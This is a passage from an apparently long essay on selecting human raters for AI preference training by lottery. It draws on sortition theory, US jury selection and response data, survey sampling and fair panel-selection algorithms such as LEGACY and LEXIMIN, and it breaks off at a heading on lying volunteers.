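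Resemblance is only a means, according to a passage by Stone quoted in *A theory of sortition, part 1 of 2* (2013), so it still needs a purpose. One purpose, proposed by the political theorist Hélène Landemore, is better decisions. In *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness* (2013), she argues that larger and more inclusive groups are smarter, other things being equal. Because only so many people can deliberate together, she recommends choosing them at random. This argument does not transfer easily to raters who never meet, since they cannot learn from one another's perspectives. *Random Selection, Democracy and Citizen Expertise* (2024) disputes Guerrero's related claim that random selection draws out citizens' expertise better than elections do.

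If the developer just wants to know what the public thinks, the panel only needs to resemble the public, but a small random panel may not. When half the population holds a view, the share of panelists who hold it typically differs from 50 percent by about 14 percentage points on a random panel of 12, and by 5 points on a panel of 100. Quotas can reduce these chance differences only for the characteristics they cover. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which applies quota-based panels to preference training, warns that demographic quotas are imperfect proxies for values and may miss important viewpoints.

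Finally, a lottery gives everyone a chance to serve. According to Greene, Guerrero puts the lifetime odds of serving in his system at roughly 12 percent, and considers this more meaningful than a voter's tiny chance of deciding an election. The odds in a lottery for raters would be far lower. If a developer drew 1,000 new raters a year from about 260 million American adults, someone eligible for sixty years would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of serving. Such a lottery is fair in that the company passes nobody over, but it gives hardly anyone a say. The equal chance to serve is therefore a much weaker reason to choose raters by lottery than the protection against friendly judges.

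### Who answers for the panel

The philosopher Cristina Lafont and the political theorist Nadia Urbinati think that an equal chance of being chosen does little for democracy either. In their book *The Lottocratic Mentality*, which Pénigaud de Mourgues reviews, they argue that it is only a chance to exercise "unilateral power over others". In an election all citizens exercise power together, and they can later vote the winners out, which they cannot do with a panel chosen by lot. *Lafont argues that normal people cannot be trusted with power* (2024) quotes Lafont as saying that citizens have no formal tools for holding the panel's members accountable or shaping the agenda, so they can only defer blindly.

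Landa and Pevnick argue that elections often produce poor representatives, but voters keep the final say, which limits the damage a representative can do. In their view, a lottery removes the temptation to pander to voters or donors, but it also removes that limit.

Lafont also worries that as successive panels study the issues and change their minds, the laws would drift away from what everyone else believes. *How Dysfunctional Must Real-World Democracies Become Before* calls this alienation, and argues that both of her concerns can be largely neutralized.

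Some defenders of sortition reply that accountability does not require elections. Lee's *Empowered Mini-Publics* (2024) points to ancient Athens, where courts and the popular assembly monitored magistrates chosen by lot and made them account for their conduct at the end of their term. It also draws on the political theorist Jane Mansbridge, who counts explaining one's decisions to the public as a form of accountability. Panel members soon return to ordinary life under the rules they have made, which gives them a reason to stay in touch with everyone else.

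Lee also argues that members can feel responsible for others, since 65 percent of those in the French climate convention said they did not speak only for themselves. Pénigaud de Mourgues, who observed the convention's final sessions, is more skeptical. He reports that a vast majority said they represented "myself" or "those who are like me", which he considers essentially the same answer. The two accounts may differ mainly in how they count people who chose the second answer. Either way, a sense of responsibility for people like oneself is much narrower than a duty to the whole public.

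Guerrero defends lotteries by distinguishing moral accountability from political accountability. He argues that lotteries can provide the moral kind, which he considers the valuable one. Greene objects that the prospect of losing office often makes people behave more responsibly. She also worries that his system gives mass movements no obvious outlet. People who dislike how a chatbot discusses their religion would face a similar problem with a rater panel, because they could not campaign to replace its members.

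The case for elections over lotteries is weaker for AI than for government, because nobody elects raters or the staff who hire them. Chatbot users already defer to people they cannot name. Choosing raters by lot takes no vote away from anyone, so it can improve on current practice even if Lafont and Urbinati are right that legislatures should not be chosen that way.

Their objection weakens the claim that a panel's choices bind the public. Pénigaud de Mourgues finds it close to absurd that resemblance alone could confer authority, and asks who would declare, "You must obey me, because I am like you". In his view, only citizens' consent can give a randomly selected body authority. Coyne requires the developer's consent and acknowledges that nobody else has consented. A developer's promise to follow a panel gives other people no reason to accept the result.

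Lafont and Urbinati would limit randomly selected panels to roles that leave the final decision to citizens. They endorse having a panel select and amend ballot measures for everyone to vote on. A rater panel could have a similarly modest role if it published its verdicts and reasons for a regulator or legislature to consider.

### Whether lay people judge well enough

Another objection is that lay people make too many mistakes. This can be tested with arithmetic if the raters are supplying evidence about a fact. Suppose that each of n people is right with probability p, that their errors are independent, and that the majority decides. For an odd number of people, the probability that the majority is right is

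P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

Here k is the number of people who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. If three experts are each right 80 percent of the time, all three will be right with probability 0.8³, or 0.512, and exactly two will be right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 0.384. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.896.

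| Panel | Each member is right | Majority is right, with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 experts | 80% | 0.90 |
| 25 lay people | 60% | 0.85 |
| 25 lay people | 45% | 0.31 |

So 25 fairly weak judges can nearly match three strong ones, and about 40 would match them. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem. If each person is right more often than not, adding people brings the majority's accuracy closer to 100 percent. If each is right less than half the time, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong. *Epistemic Democracy and Sortition* (2014), a review of Landemore's book *Democratic Reason*, notes that her argument builds on the theorem and assumes people are better than random on average. That assumption may be reasonable for everyday questions, but it is much less safe for a question about drug interactions, where a confident wrong answer could fool most people.

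Independence is also doubtful, because raters read the same two answers and may fall for the same tricks. Suppose the 25 lay people are each right 70 percent of the time on three-quarters of the prompts, but only 30 percent of the time on the rest, where the worse answer is longer and more polished. Each is still right 60 percent of the time overall, but the majority is now right only 74 percent of the time, down from 85 percent. A panel of a million would be right only 75 percent of the time, because it would still be wrong on nearly every misleading prompt.

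Experts share errors too, especially if they had the same training. If the three experts are right 90 percent of the time on the ordinary prompts and 50 percent on the misleading ones, the accuracy of their majority vote falls from 0.90 to 0.85. If everyone always makes the same mistakes, a panel is no more accurate than one of its members. A developer would therefore gain more from raters who make different mistakes than from many similar raters.

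The reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, so it can average out raters' independent errors even when only one rater judges each comparison, as was usual for InstructGPT. But if raters share an error, the model will learn it as if it were a preference.

All this assumes that one answer is correct. When the question is what the public prefers, the same formula gives the chance that a random panel's majority will match the public's. If 60 percent of people favor an answer, most members of a random panel of 25 will favor it about 85 percent of the time. Three experts would have no advantage here unless they knew the public's tastes.

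### Hand-picked juries

American courts have tried choosing jurors for their superior judgment. Under the "key man" system, jury commissioners asked prominent members of the community to suggest men known for their intelligence and honesty. People called these "blue ribbon" juries. In a 1967 survey, 60 percent of federal courts still relied mainly on this system to find jurors.

Congress ended the key-man system in federal courts with the Jury Selection and Service Act of 1968, which established the federal fair cross-section rule and every citizen's right to be considered. The key-man system could satisfy neither. Prominent people suggested people they knew, so a farmhand with excellent judgment was unlikely to be suggested, even if nobody meant to exclude him. "Intelligence and probity" also had no agreed measure, so commissioners were free to favor people like themselves. Congress kept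 a few basic tests and required a random draw from those who passed. The Act didn't cover state courts, so Hidalgo County's commissioners could continue to hand-pick grand jurors into the 1970s.

A developer that hires specialist raters, as xAI does, has a better argument than the jury commissioners had, because anyone can check whether a person has a chemistry degree. The panel becomes more like a blue-ribbon jury if the developer picks specialists on a general impression of quality or has them judge matters outside their field. Congress's 1968 solution would work here too. A developer could publish a minimum test for each kind of question and draw lots among those who pass. For example, randomly chosen pharmacists would judge answers about doses.

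### What jurors have that raters lack

Even a panel chosen exactly like a jury would work under different conditions. Jurors hear both sides, and each side has a strong incentive to expose weaknesses in the other's evidence. A rater sees two answers with nobody arguing for either, so if both contain the same false claim, no one is there to point it out.

Jurors also receive instructions on the law, and some developers similarly give raters principles to apply. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) describes rating against a narrow set of principles as "jury-style" and contrasts it with rating that leaves more to personal judgment. The comparison with a jury is limited because a judge explains law that the parties did not write for the case, whereas the developer writes the principles raters use to judge its own product.

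Jurors also discuss a single case before they decide, while raters usually work alone and go straight on to the next prompt. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters' responses often represent no genuine preference, and that this is pervasive on complex questions about values. If that is right, better selection alone will not solve the problem, because the developer would learn little about what the public wants from even a perfectly representative sample of people who answer without a settled view.

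Giving raters information may matter more than having them discuss the answers. Pénigaud de Mourgues concludes that the judgments of citizens' assemblies depend more on the information members receive than on their debates. *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* cites an Australian study in which information changed minds more than discussion did, though discussion still had a significant effect. Giving raters a short statement of the best case for each answer could therefore achieve much of what a group discussion would, at a lower cost.

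Informing the panel also makes it less like the public, as Lafont has argued about deliberating assemblies. Whether this is a loss again depends on the raters' role. A developer that wants to know which answers people like now should not inform its raters first, but members of a panel meant to settle a dispute with authority need to know what they are deciding.

A jury decides what one defendant did, and its verdict applies to that case. Raters' choices affect how a model answers prompts that none of them has seen, so their power is closer to a legislature's. People who accept twelve strangers deciding a burglary case may reasonably want more control over a panel that shapes millions of conversations. Yet each comparison gets far less attention than a trial, because one rater may judge hundreds of them.

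### Public authority and private control

Coyne thinks that evidence and authority can be combined, and borrows an argument from the philosopher David Estlund. Estlund holds that people have reason to comply with jury verdicts both because juries tend to get the facts right and because their members are randomly selected. A developer could select raters by lottery, but would have to do more to support a claim of accuracy, because the usual rating task lacks most of a trial's safeguards against error.

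Coyne worries mainly that developers will claim the benefits of a public panel without giving up control. He compares this to "agency laundering", a term from Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham. For example, a company might announce that ordinary citizens decided how its chatbot talks about abortion. If the company chose the prompts, wrote detailed guidelines and discarded raters who disagreed with it, then it still largely made the decision itself. The announcement would make the citizens seem partly responsible for any harm that followed.

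Giving a panel real power to decide also has a drawback. The developer then has some excuse for not intervening, and it may become unclear who should answer for a harmful result. Coyne therefore sees a case for keeping some decisions, and the blame for them, with the developer.

He thinks a panel can be independent even if the developer sets it up. Governments create agencies that make decisions independently of them, and a company could do the same by fixing the rules in advance and then not interfering. Outsiders would need evidence that it had done so, and the most convincing would be a public record of cases in which the company disagreed with the panel but still trained its model on the panel's choice.

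## Drawing names at random and getting people to serve

Once a developer knows which community its raters should represent, it needs a list of that community's members and a way to get the people it draws to take part. American courts have long lists and can punish people who ignore a summons, yet more than half of those they summon never become available for jury service. A lottery stops organizers from picking the names, but it cannot reach people who are missing from the list or make the people it draws respond.

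### What a random draw guarantees

In a simple random draw, every name on the list has the same chance of being picked. If a developer draws 1,000 names from a list of two million, each person's chance is 1 in 2,000. Over many draws, each group's average share of the names drawn will match its share of the list.

A single draw can turn out quite differently. If a group makes up a share p of a large list, the probability that a panel of n people includes none of its members is

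P(none) = (1 − p)^n

A group that makes up 10 percent of the public has a 28 percent chance of having no members on a randomly drawn twelve-person jury, as mentioned earlier. On a panel of forty, the chance is about 1.5 percent.

| Group's share of the list | Absent from a panel of 12 | Absent from a panel of 40 | Absent from a panel of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 0.01% | Almost never |
| 10% | 28% | 1.5% | 0.003% |
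| 5% | 54% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 89% | 67% | 37% |

A randomly drawn panel needs 44 members to have less than a 1 percent chance of leaving out a group that makes up 10 percent of the population. It needs 90 members for a group of 5 percent and 459 for a group of 1 percent. A group that is included may still have little influence. A 10 percent group will average four members on a panel of forty, but about 8 percent of the time it will have one or none. The more groups a developer cares about, the more likely the panel is to miss at least one. With five separate groups of 10 percent each, a panel of forty will do so about 7 percent of the time.

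An unrepresentative draw matters less to a developer than to a defendant, who gets only one jury. A reward model can be trained on comparisons from many panels together. Ten successive panels of twelve provide 120 raters, and a group that makes up 10 percent of the list would almost never be missing from all ten. But bigger or more frequent panels only reduce the effects of chance. If the list itself is skewed, or if some groups rarely respond, the same shortfall will appear in every panel.

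### From 37 million summonses to 1.3 million jurors

In *Volume and Frequency of Jury Trials in State Courts*, Hannaford-Agor and Moffett (2023) estimate that US state courts mailed about 37.3 million jury summonses in 2019 and held 125,222 jury trials. Their figures come from a survey by the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that supports state courts. Trials averaged 10.2 jurors, so fewer than 1.3 million people were sworn in as jurors, or about one for every 29 summonses.

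The same survey covers the stages in between. *Performance Measures for Jury Operations* (Hannaford-Agor and Moffett, 2023) reports how many people were qualified and available, and how many of those the courts used. Applying its averages to the national total gives a rough estimate of how many people reach each stage.

| Stage | People in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Courts mail a summons | 37.3 million |
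| Qualified and available | About 16.4 million |
| Told to report | About 10.8 million |
| Sent to a courtroom | About 8.2 million |
| Needed for jury selection | About 3.7 million |
| Sworn in | About 1.3 million |

The figure of 16.4 million assumes that 44 percent of summonses produced a qualified and available person. That was the average in courts that send the summons and the qualification questionnaire together, as about 70 percent of the courts surveyed do. The average was only 33 percent in courts that send the questionnaire first, so the true total is probably somewhat lower. The estimate of 10.8 million people told to report is close to the figure of about 11 million a year in *Citizens on Call*, a policy paper from COSCA, the association of state court administrators.

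Most of the losses in the lower half of the table don't harm representation. Courts send people home because a case has settled or because they called too many, and neither reason has much to do with who those people are. The earlier losses are more worrying because they depend on people's circumstances.

Some states draw the names of potential jurors from a single source list. According to the National Center for State Courts, Mississippi and Montana use registered voters, while Florida, Michigan, Nevada and Oklahoma use licensed drivers. Adding a second list does not always help, since the same people may be missing from both. In *Racial Representation in Durham County Jury List*, Brook and Pearson (2023) found that Black, Indigenous and other minority citizens of the North Carolina county were underrepresented among both voters and drivers, and therefore on the combined list too.

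Combining lists can also make the draw less random, because someone who both votes and drives may appear twice, which roughly doubles their chance of selection unless the court spots the duplicate. Names of people who have moved away also inflate the list. The National Center for State Courts' *Eliminating Shadows and Ghosts*, a study of jury lists in three states, recommends keeping the number of names as close as possible to the number of people the list should cover, and treats a list above 110 percent of that number as having substantial room for improvement. The center's summary of the findings, *Quality, not quantity, is the key to more diverse master jury lists* (2022), concludes that accurate lists and better removal of duplicates do more for diversity than adding names.

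Courts lose more people after mailing the summonses. In courts that use a single mailing, the postal service returned an average of 12 percent of summonses in 2019, and another 14 percent of recipients did not respond or turn up. The two groups are hard to separate because some undelivered letters never come back. When nonresponse in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, reached 48 percent in 2022, the district clerk commissioned a study to find out why. Many people had never received the summons, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Report recommends ways courts can increase juror response and participation* (2024).

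Most of the people surveyed for that study didn't respond either. RTI International, a research institute that worked on it, reports that the clerk randomly selected 5,000 people who had failed to respond or appear, and that 240 of them answered the survey. The answers come from fewer than 5 percent of those selected, probably the ones who were easiest to reach.

Disqualification removed 11 percent of the people summoned in these courts, and exemptions, such as those for old age or for caring for a child, removed 10 percent. Courts excused a further 9 percent, for reasons such as poor health, lost income or lack of transport, and deferred 7 percent to a later date. (The averages add up to slightly more than 100 percent.)

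Courts that send a questionnaire before the summons lose people at both stages. Some people qualify but move before the summons arrives, and others answer the questionnaire but then fail to appear. Nonresponse over both stages came to 21 percent. A developer that asks prospective raters to fill in a form, pass a test, sign a contract and complete a training course should expect to lose some people at every step, especially those with little spare time.

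### Who reaches the jury pool in Houston

The most detailed evidence on what these losses do to juries also comes from Harris County. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2021), in *Unequal Jury Representation and Its Consequences*, studied about 300,000 people who had answered a summons there between 2005 and 2012 and joined the venire for a felony trial. The court did not record their race, so the researchers used their zip codes. For each one they calculated

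representation ratio = share of all venire members from the zip code / share of the county's adults who live there

A ratio of 1 means proportional representation. A quarter of the zip codes had ratios below 0.61 and another quarter had ratios above 1.39. The overrepresented zip codes were whiter, richer and mostly suburban. On average, Black residents made up 26.3 percent of the population in underrepresented zip codes and 10.1 percent in overrepresented ones. The underrepresented zip codes also tended to have a disproportionately large share of the defendants.

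The ratios for seated juries were much like those for the venires, so most of the imbalance existed before lawyers questioned anyone. Anwar and colleagues could not tell whether the imbalance came from the source list or from people not responding, because the county did not give them data on who had received a summons.

They then asked whether the imbalance affected trials. They compared venires rather than seated juries, because lawyers choose whom to remove with the case in mind, while the venires were close to random. The court assigned each trial about 65 of the people who had turned up that day, and by chance some of these groups contained more suburban residents than others. The researchers checked that the mix was unrelated to the defendant and the charge, then compared outcomes in 734 trials in which the defendant could receive a life sentence. Juries in these trials decided the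 sentence as well as the verdict.

Black defendants received longer sentences, and were more likely to get life, when more of the venire came from the most overrepresented areas. There was no significant effect for white or Hispanic defendants. The researchers estimated that representing every area in proportion to its population would have shortened Black defendants' average sentence by almost 15 years, counting acquittals as zero, and reduced the median from 31.5 years to 16. The probability of a life sentence would have fallen by 67 percent.

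Anwar and colleagues treat these estimates as an upper bound. Their population figures came from the 2000 census, so fast-growing suburbs look more overrepresented than they were. The simulation also assumes that more jurors from underrepresented areas would decide like those who already turn up. Since the data don't include jurors' race, the effect could come from having more Black jurors, from the views of people in integrated neighborhoods, or from something else that varies by area.

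An earlier study by the same three economists did have data on race. In felony trials in Florida, juries drawn from all-white venires convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. The gap disappeared when the venire included at least one Black person, even though that person often did not end up on the jury.

*Are Juries Racially Discriminatory* (Hoekstra, Oh and Tangvatcharapong, 2025), however, found no racial discrimination by grand jurors, who did not see the defendants but could sometimes guess their race from their names. It estimated that racial bias explained at most 0.3 percent of the gap between Black and white felony conviction rates. This study compares how grand jurors treat different defendants, whereas the Texas and Florida studies compare different groups of jurors. Both findings could be right, particularly since the decision to charge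 leaves less room for personal judgment than a choice between five years and life. Raters' backgrounds probably also matter most where raters have the most discretion.

Anwar and colleagues suggest sending more summonses to the zip codes that produce too few jurors. If one neighborhood yields a juror from every ten letters and another of the same size yields one from every thirty, the court would send three times as many letters to the second. A handful of jurisdictions already do this at fairly low cost. It makes the number of jurors from each area proportional to its population, whatever caused the shortfall, but the people who respond may still differ from their neighbors who don't.

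### Pay and compulsion

Jury service can cost people more than they can afford. McMurdie, Carroll and colleagues point out in *Arizona's Elimination of Peremptory Challenges* that hourly workers may lose their wages and contract workers may lose jobs. Arizona pays jurors mileage plus $12 a day, which is $1.50 an hour for an eight-hour day. A retired person or someone whose employer keeps paying them can accept that, but a self-employed cleaner may have to ask to be excused. Black and Hispanic workers in Arizona earn about 72 and 68 cents for every dollar that white workers earn, so hardship excuses could easily make juries whiter.

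The state has a separate fund for jurors who would lose income. It used to help only jurors who served more than five days, but the legislature removed this condition in 2022. Any trial juror whose employer does not pay them in full can now ask for between $40 and $300 a day, depending on what they normally earn.

A flat fee of $100 more than covers a day's lost wages for someone who earns $60 a day, but not for someone who earns $250, so it affects who can afford to serve. Replacing each person's lost income makes service affordable for both. A developer that did this would pay raters different amounts for identical work, however, which many of them would probably resent. It could instead let people rate in the evenings or at weekends, when fewer of them would have to give up paid work.

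McMurdie and colleagues expect the fund to improve response rates but do not report a measured effect. Arizona also abolished peremptory challenges in 2022, so comparing its juries before and after that year could not isolate the effect of pay.

The evidence from Harris County is weaker still. *Increasing Jury Duty Appearance and Response Rates*, from the county's Office of County Administration, gives figures for 2018 to 2020, when jurors received $6 for their first day. Black residents made up 22 percent of adult citizens but 16 percent of the people who appeared, and Hispanic residents made up 29 percent but only 19 percent. In a survey for the county, 74 percent of Black and 82 percent of Hispanic participants said they would be more likely to respond if the first day paid $40. People often overestimate how likely they are to do something, and a better offer would also attract people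 from groups that already respond. The county's analysts concluded that higher pay works best when combined with reminders and outreach.

Compulsion also has limits, because a threat works only on people who receive it and believe it. An older newsletter from the National Center for State Courts describes a judge in Houston who followed up with certified letters, only about 40 percent of which reached the person. Some recipients had a valid reason for not serving, and the judge ordered the others to appear and fined them. Hannaford-Agor and Moffett note that many courts do not consistently enforce the duty to return the first questionnaire, and that nonresponse tends to grow when courts leave it unchecked, often reducing diversity.

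### When nobody has to answer

Citizens' assemblies cannot compel anyone to serve, and few people accept their invitations. *Fair Algorithms for Selecting Citizens' Assemblies* (2021), an earlier paper by Flanigan and colleagues, puts the usual share at 2 to 5 percent. The organizers of Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, sent 30,000 letters and heard from roughly 1,700 people willing to take part, just under 6 percent of the number of letters sent. Because each letter went to a household, the share of individuals who volunteered was lower.

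A low response rate does not distort the pool if everyone is equally unlikely to respond. Suppose that a group makes up a share p of the population, that its members respond at rate r, and that everyone else responds at rate s. Then

group's share of the pool = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × s)

If a group makes up 30 percent of the population, and 40 percent of its members answer a jury summons while 50 percent of other people do, the group makes up about 26 percent of the pool. If 2 percent of its members accept an assembly's invitation while 6 percent of other people do, its share is 12.5 percent. The group is more underrepresented in the second case, even though the gap between the rates is smaller (4 points instead of 10), because other people are three times as likely to respond as its members are.

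A high response rate limits how much the pool can differ from the people invited. If 90 percent of them take part, a group that makes up 30 percent of those invited will make up at least 22 percent of the pool, even if everyone who refuses belongs to it. At a response rate of 5 percent, the group could be missing altogether. Sending more invitations on the same terms would produce a larger pool with the same distortion. Quotas can correct only for the characteristics they cover.

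More people may agree to rate AI outputs than to join an assembly, because raters can work at home for an hour at a time, while assembly members give up several days and often have to travel. But a letter from a technology company carries less authority than one from a government, and many recipients would take it for advertising or a scam. An invitation from a university or public body might work better.

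### Where a developer could get its names

A developer has no jury wheel, but in the United States it could draw addresses at random from the postal service's list of delivery points, which covers nearly all homes. It would write to each address and ask for a particular adult, such as the one with the next birthday, so that the most enthusiastic member of the household is not always the one who replies. Someone who lives alone is then four times as likely to be picked as someone who shares a home with three other adults, which the developer can correct by giving more weight to answers from people who live with other adults. The method would still miss people without a fixed address, and people without internet access would need a device and a connection.

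Survey organizations have already done much of this work. Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel is a group of people who have agreed to take surveys regularly, and Pew now recruits them by drawing addresses at random. Survey researchers call such a group probability-based because each member had a known chance of selection. NORC and Ipsos run similar groups that outside clients can pay to use. A developer could draw raters from one of them within days instead of waiting months for replies by post.

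These groups are also partly self-selected. If we count everyone who ignored the original invitation or later dropped out, Pew's surveys have a response rate of about 3 percent, roughly the same as a citizens' assembly. People who have agreed to answer short surveys may also refuse to spend hours comparing chatbot answers, so the developer would need to record who declines.

Most online samples are opt-in instead: people join after seeing an advertisement or looking for paid surveys. These are convenience samples, like the rater pools developers now use. Pew's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) tested three samples of each type against 28 benchmarks, many of them from government surveys. After weighting, the probability-based samples were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. For adults under 30 and for Hispanic adults, the average error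 in the opt-in samples was about 11 points.

Some of that error came from people who gave false answers, a problem that calls for screening. The benchmarks also measured facts about people's lives, not their preferences, so errors in preference comparisons could be larger or smaller. Still, the comparison suggests that how people enter a sample matters even when few of them respond. A lottery among members of an opt-in site would give each member an equal chance of becoming a rater, but the sample would still reflect whatever is unusual about the people who sign up.

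The last option is for the developer to draw from its own users. This is cheap, but duplicates are a problem, as they are with jury lists, because someone with a personal account and a work account has two chances of being drawn. The developer also has to draw accounts rather than conversations. If it invites people at random moments while they are chatting, someone who uses the product fifty times a week is about fifty times as likely to be invited as someone who uses it once.

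| Source of names | Who has no chance of selection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random addresses | People without a fixed address | Slow, and few people reply |
| Probability-based survey group | Much the same people | Members have already agreed to answer surveys |
| The developer's own users | Everyone who does not use the product | Duplicate accounts, and too many heavy users if the draw is by conversation |
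| Opt-in online site | Everyone who has not signed up | Unknown chances of selection and larger errors |

An existing probability-based group looks like the best starting point for a panel meant to represent the American public. It avoids the main fault of opt-in sites, and the developer does not have to build a recruitment system first.

### Sampling without a world register

No list covers everyone in the world, and some countries have no reliable register of their own. A developer that wants a global panel could still give people roughly equal chances by drawing places first and people second. Suppose that it draws m districts, with each district's chance proportional to its population, and then k people at random within each. If a district has N people and the world has W, a resident's chance of selection is

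(m × N / W) × (k / N) = m × k / W

The district's population cancels out, so someone in a small town has the same chance of being drawn as someone in a large city. The developer needs population counts for every district, but names or addresses only for the districts it draws. Where no list of names or addresses exists, interviewers can visit homes along a random route.

Drawing several people from each selected district saves a lot of work but makes the sample less informative, because people in the same place tend to think alike. Statisticians estimate the loss by dividing the number of people by 1 + (k − 1) × ρ, where k is the number of people drawn per district and ρ measures how similar neighbors' answers are. With 200 districts, five people in each and a ρ of 0.1, a panel of 1,000 gives about as much information as 714 people drawn independently.

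The 2021 Global Assembly, a citizens' assembly on climate change, used a version of this method. Its organizers drew 100 places at random, with populous areas more likely to be drawn, and local organizations recruited several people near each one. A second lottery then chose the members from these recruits. Local recruitment was the weak point because organizations that approach people in the street or through their own contacts can easily miss those they don't normally meet. A developer could reduce that risk by giving recruiters a random list of homes to visit and recording every refusal. But it would have to find a trustworthy partner in each place, and in some countries residents may not feel safe giving a foreign company their opinions on politics or religion.

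## Choosing a balanced panel from volunteers

Citizens' assemblies use quotas to correct for an unrepresentative pool of volunteers, but many lotteries can meet the same quotas. Some give certain volunteers almost no chance of a seat, and others let people improve their chances by lying about themselves.

### The selection problem

The organizers start with a pool of n volunteers whose relevant characteristics they know. They want a panel of k people, and they set a lower and an upper quota for each characteristic. A panel is valid if it has k members and meets every quota. A selection rule gives each valid panel a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. Then

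selection probability of a volunteer = sum of the probabilities of all valid panels that include them

The selection probabilities across the pool always add up to k, because every panel has k seats. A rule can raise one person's chance only by lowering someone else's. If everyone had the same chance, it would be k/n.

Quotas usually make equal chances of selection impossible. The climate panel of 100 described earlier needs at least 16 people who are "not very concerned" about climate change. In *Mini-Public Selection*, Flanigan and colleagues imagine that only 50 of 1,000 volunteers hold this view. Those 50 must then have an average chance of at least 32 percent, which leaves the other volunteers with less than 9 percent on average.

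In a smaller pool, each volunteer's chance of selection can be worked out by hand. Suppose a developer has twelve volunteers: six male graduates, two female graduates, two male non-graduates and two female non-graduates. It wants a panel of four with exactly two men, two women, two graduates and two non-graduates. A plain lottery would give each volunteer a one-in-three chance, but only 64 of the 495 possible panels meet the quotas, so the lottery would produce an invalid panel 87 percent of the time.

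If a valid panel has x male graduates, its other 2 − x men are non-graduates and its other 2 − x graduates are women, which leaves x seats for female non-graduates. Every valid panel therefore has equal numbers of male graduates and female non-graduates, although the pool has three times as many male graduates as female non-graduates.

| Male graduates | Female graduates | Male non-graduates | Female non-graduates | Number of such panels |
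|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 48 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 |

### Filling one seat at a time

Older methods are greedy, which means that they fill one seat at a time and deal with whichever quota looks most urgent. The Sortition Foundation, a British organization that recruits citizens' assemblies, used a greedy method that Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, call LEGACY. Before each draw, it calculates for every characteristic

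need = (lower quota − members already chosen with the characteristic) / (volunteers left with the characteristic)

The method then draws the next member at random from the volunteers who have the characteristic with the greatest need. Once a characteristic reaches its upper quota, everyone else who has it leaves the pool. If the method cannot fill the panel within the quotas, it starts again.

These steps determine each volunteer's chance of being chosen, without anyone deciding what that chance should be. Flanigan and colleagues show how badly this can turn out with a panel of 200 that needs at least 99 men, 99 women, 99 liberals and 99 conservatives. The pool contains 1,000 conservative men, 999 liberal women and one conservative woman.

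Liberals start with the greatest need, because there are slightly fewer of them than of men, women or conservatives. The first member is a liberal, who has to be a woman. Men now have the greatest need, so the next member is a man, who has to be conservative. The draws alternate in this way for the first 198 seats, so the conservative woman can be drawn only for one of the last two, and her chance of being selected is at most 0.2 percent. Yet drawing 100 men and 100 women at random would meet all the quotas and give everybody a 10 percent chance.

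### Raising the lowest chance

Flanigan and colleagues developed LEXIMIN to replace the greedy method. It sets each volunteer's chance of selection before drawing the panel. Among all lotteries over valid panels, it picks the one that makes the lowest chance of any volunteer as high as possible. If several lotteries tie, it picks the one with the highest second-lowest chance, and so on.

In the twelve-person pool, let x be the average number of male graduates on the panel. Each of the six male graduates then has a chance of x/6 of being selected. The two female non-graduates also fill x seats on average, so each has a chance of x/2. Each female graduate and each male non-graduate has a chance of (2 − x)/2.

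Raising x helps the male graduates but hurts the female graduates and male non-graduates. The lowest chance is therefore highest when these groups' chances are equal:

x/6 = (2 − x)/2, so x = 1.5

Members of these three groups each have a chance of 0.25, and female non-graduates each have a chance of 0.75. Any other value of x would give someone a chance below 0.25. The developer can produce these chances by choosing a panel with one member from each of the four groups half the time, and a panel of two male graduates and two female non-graduates the other half.

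Real pools have far too many valid panels to list. Flanigan and colleagues prove that the fairest lottery needs at most n + 1 of them, where n is the number of volunteers in the pool. Their program starts with a few valid panels, finds the fairest lottery over those, and searches for another panel that would improve it. It stops when no such panel exists. On ten real pools, the program took between one second and 67 minutes on a 2017 laptop.

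Six organizations in Europe and North America supplied the ten pools, five of which appear in the table. The LEGACY figures are upper limits, because the researchers estimated them by running the method thousands of times.

| Volunteers | Seats | Chance if all were equal | Lowest chance under LEGACY | Lowest chance under LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | 0.03% or less | 2.6% |
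| 825 | 75 | 9.1% | 0.03% or less | 2.4% |
| 342 | 170 | 49.7% | 2.24% or less | 32.5% |
| 161 | 44 | 27.3% | 0.15% or less | 8.6% |
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | 14.9% or less | 20.0% |

The largest pool has the same numbers of volunteers and seats that *Sortition*, a set of lecture slides (Procaccia, 2025), gives for Climate Assembly UK. In nine of the ten pools, LEGACY left at least one volunteer with a chance of selection close to zero. The exception was the smallest pool, because its quotas ruled out relatively few panels.

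LEXIMIN improved the chances of many volunteers. In the typical pool, 46 percent had a lower chance of selection under LEGACY than anyone had under LEXIMIN. The worst-off were people with many characteristics that were overrepresented among the volunteers. Such people are more likely to volunteer, but not by enough to make up for their low chance of selection. Flanigan and colleagues calculate that they would typically have to volunteer more than 100 times as often as the average person, which is impossible when 2 to 5 percent of people accept an invitation.

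If a developer used LEGACY, the training data could lack the preferences of people with certain mixes of characteristics, no matter how many panels the developer convened.

LEXIMIN also allows a public draw. For an assembly in Michigan, the researchers converted LEXIMIN's lottery into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and the organizers drew the three digits with lottery machines. Volunteers could look up how many of the panels they were on, so someone on 47 of them could see that they had a 4.7 percent chance of being chosen. A developer could publish such a list before the draw, with code numbers in place of names, to show that it had not picked friendly raters from the pool.

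### The reward for lying

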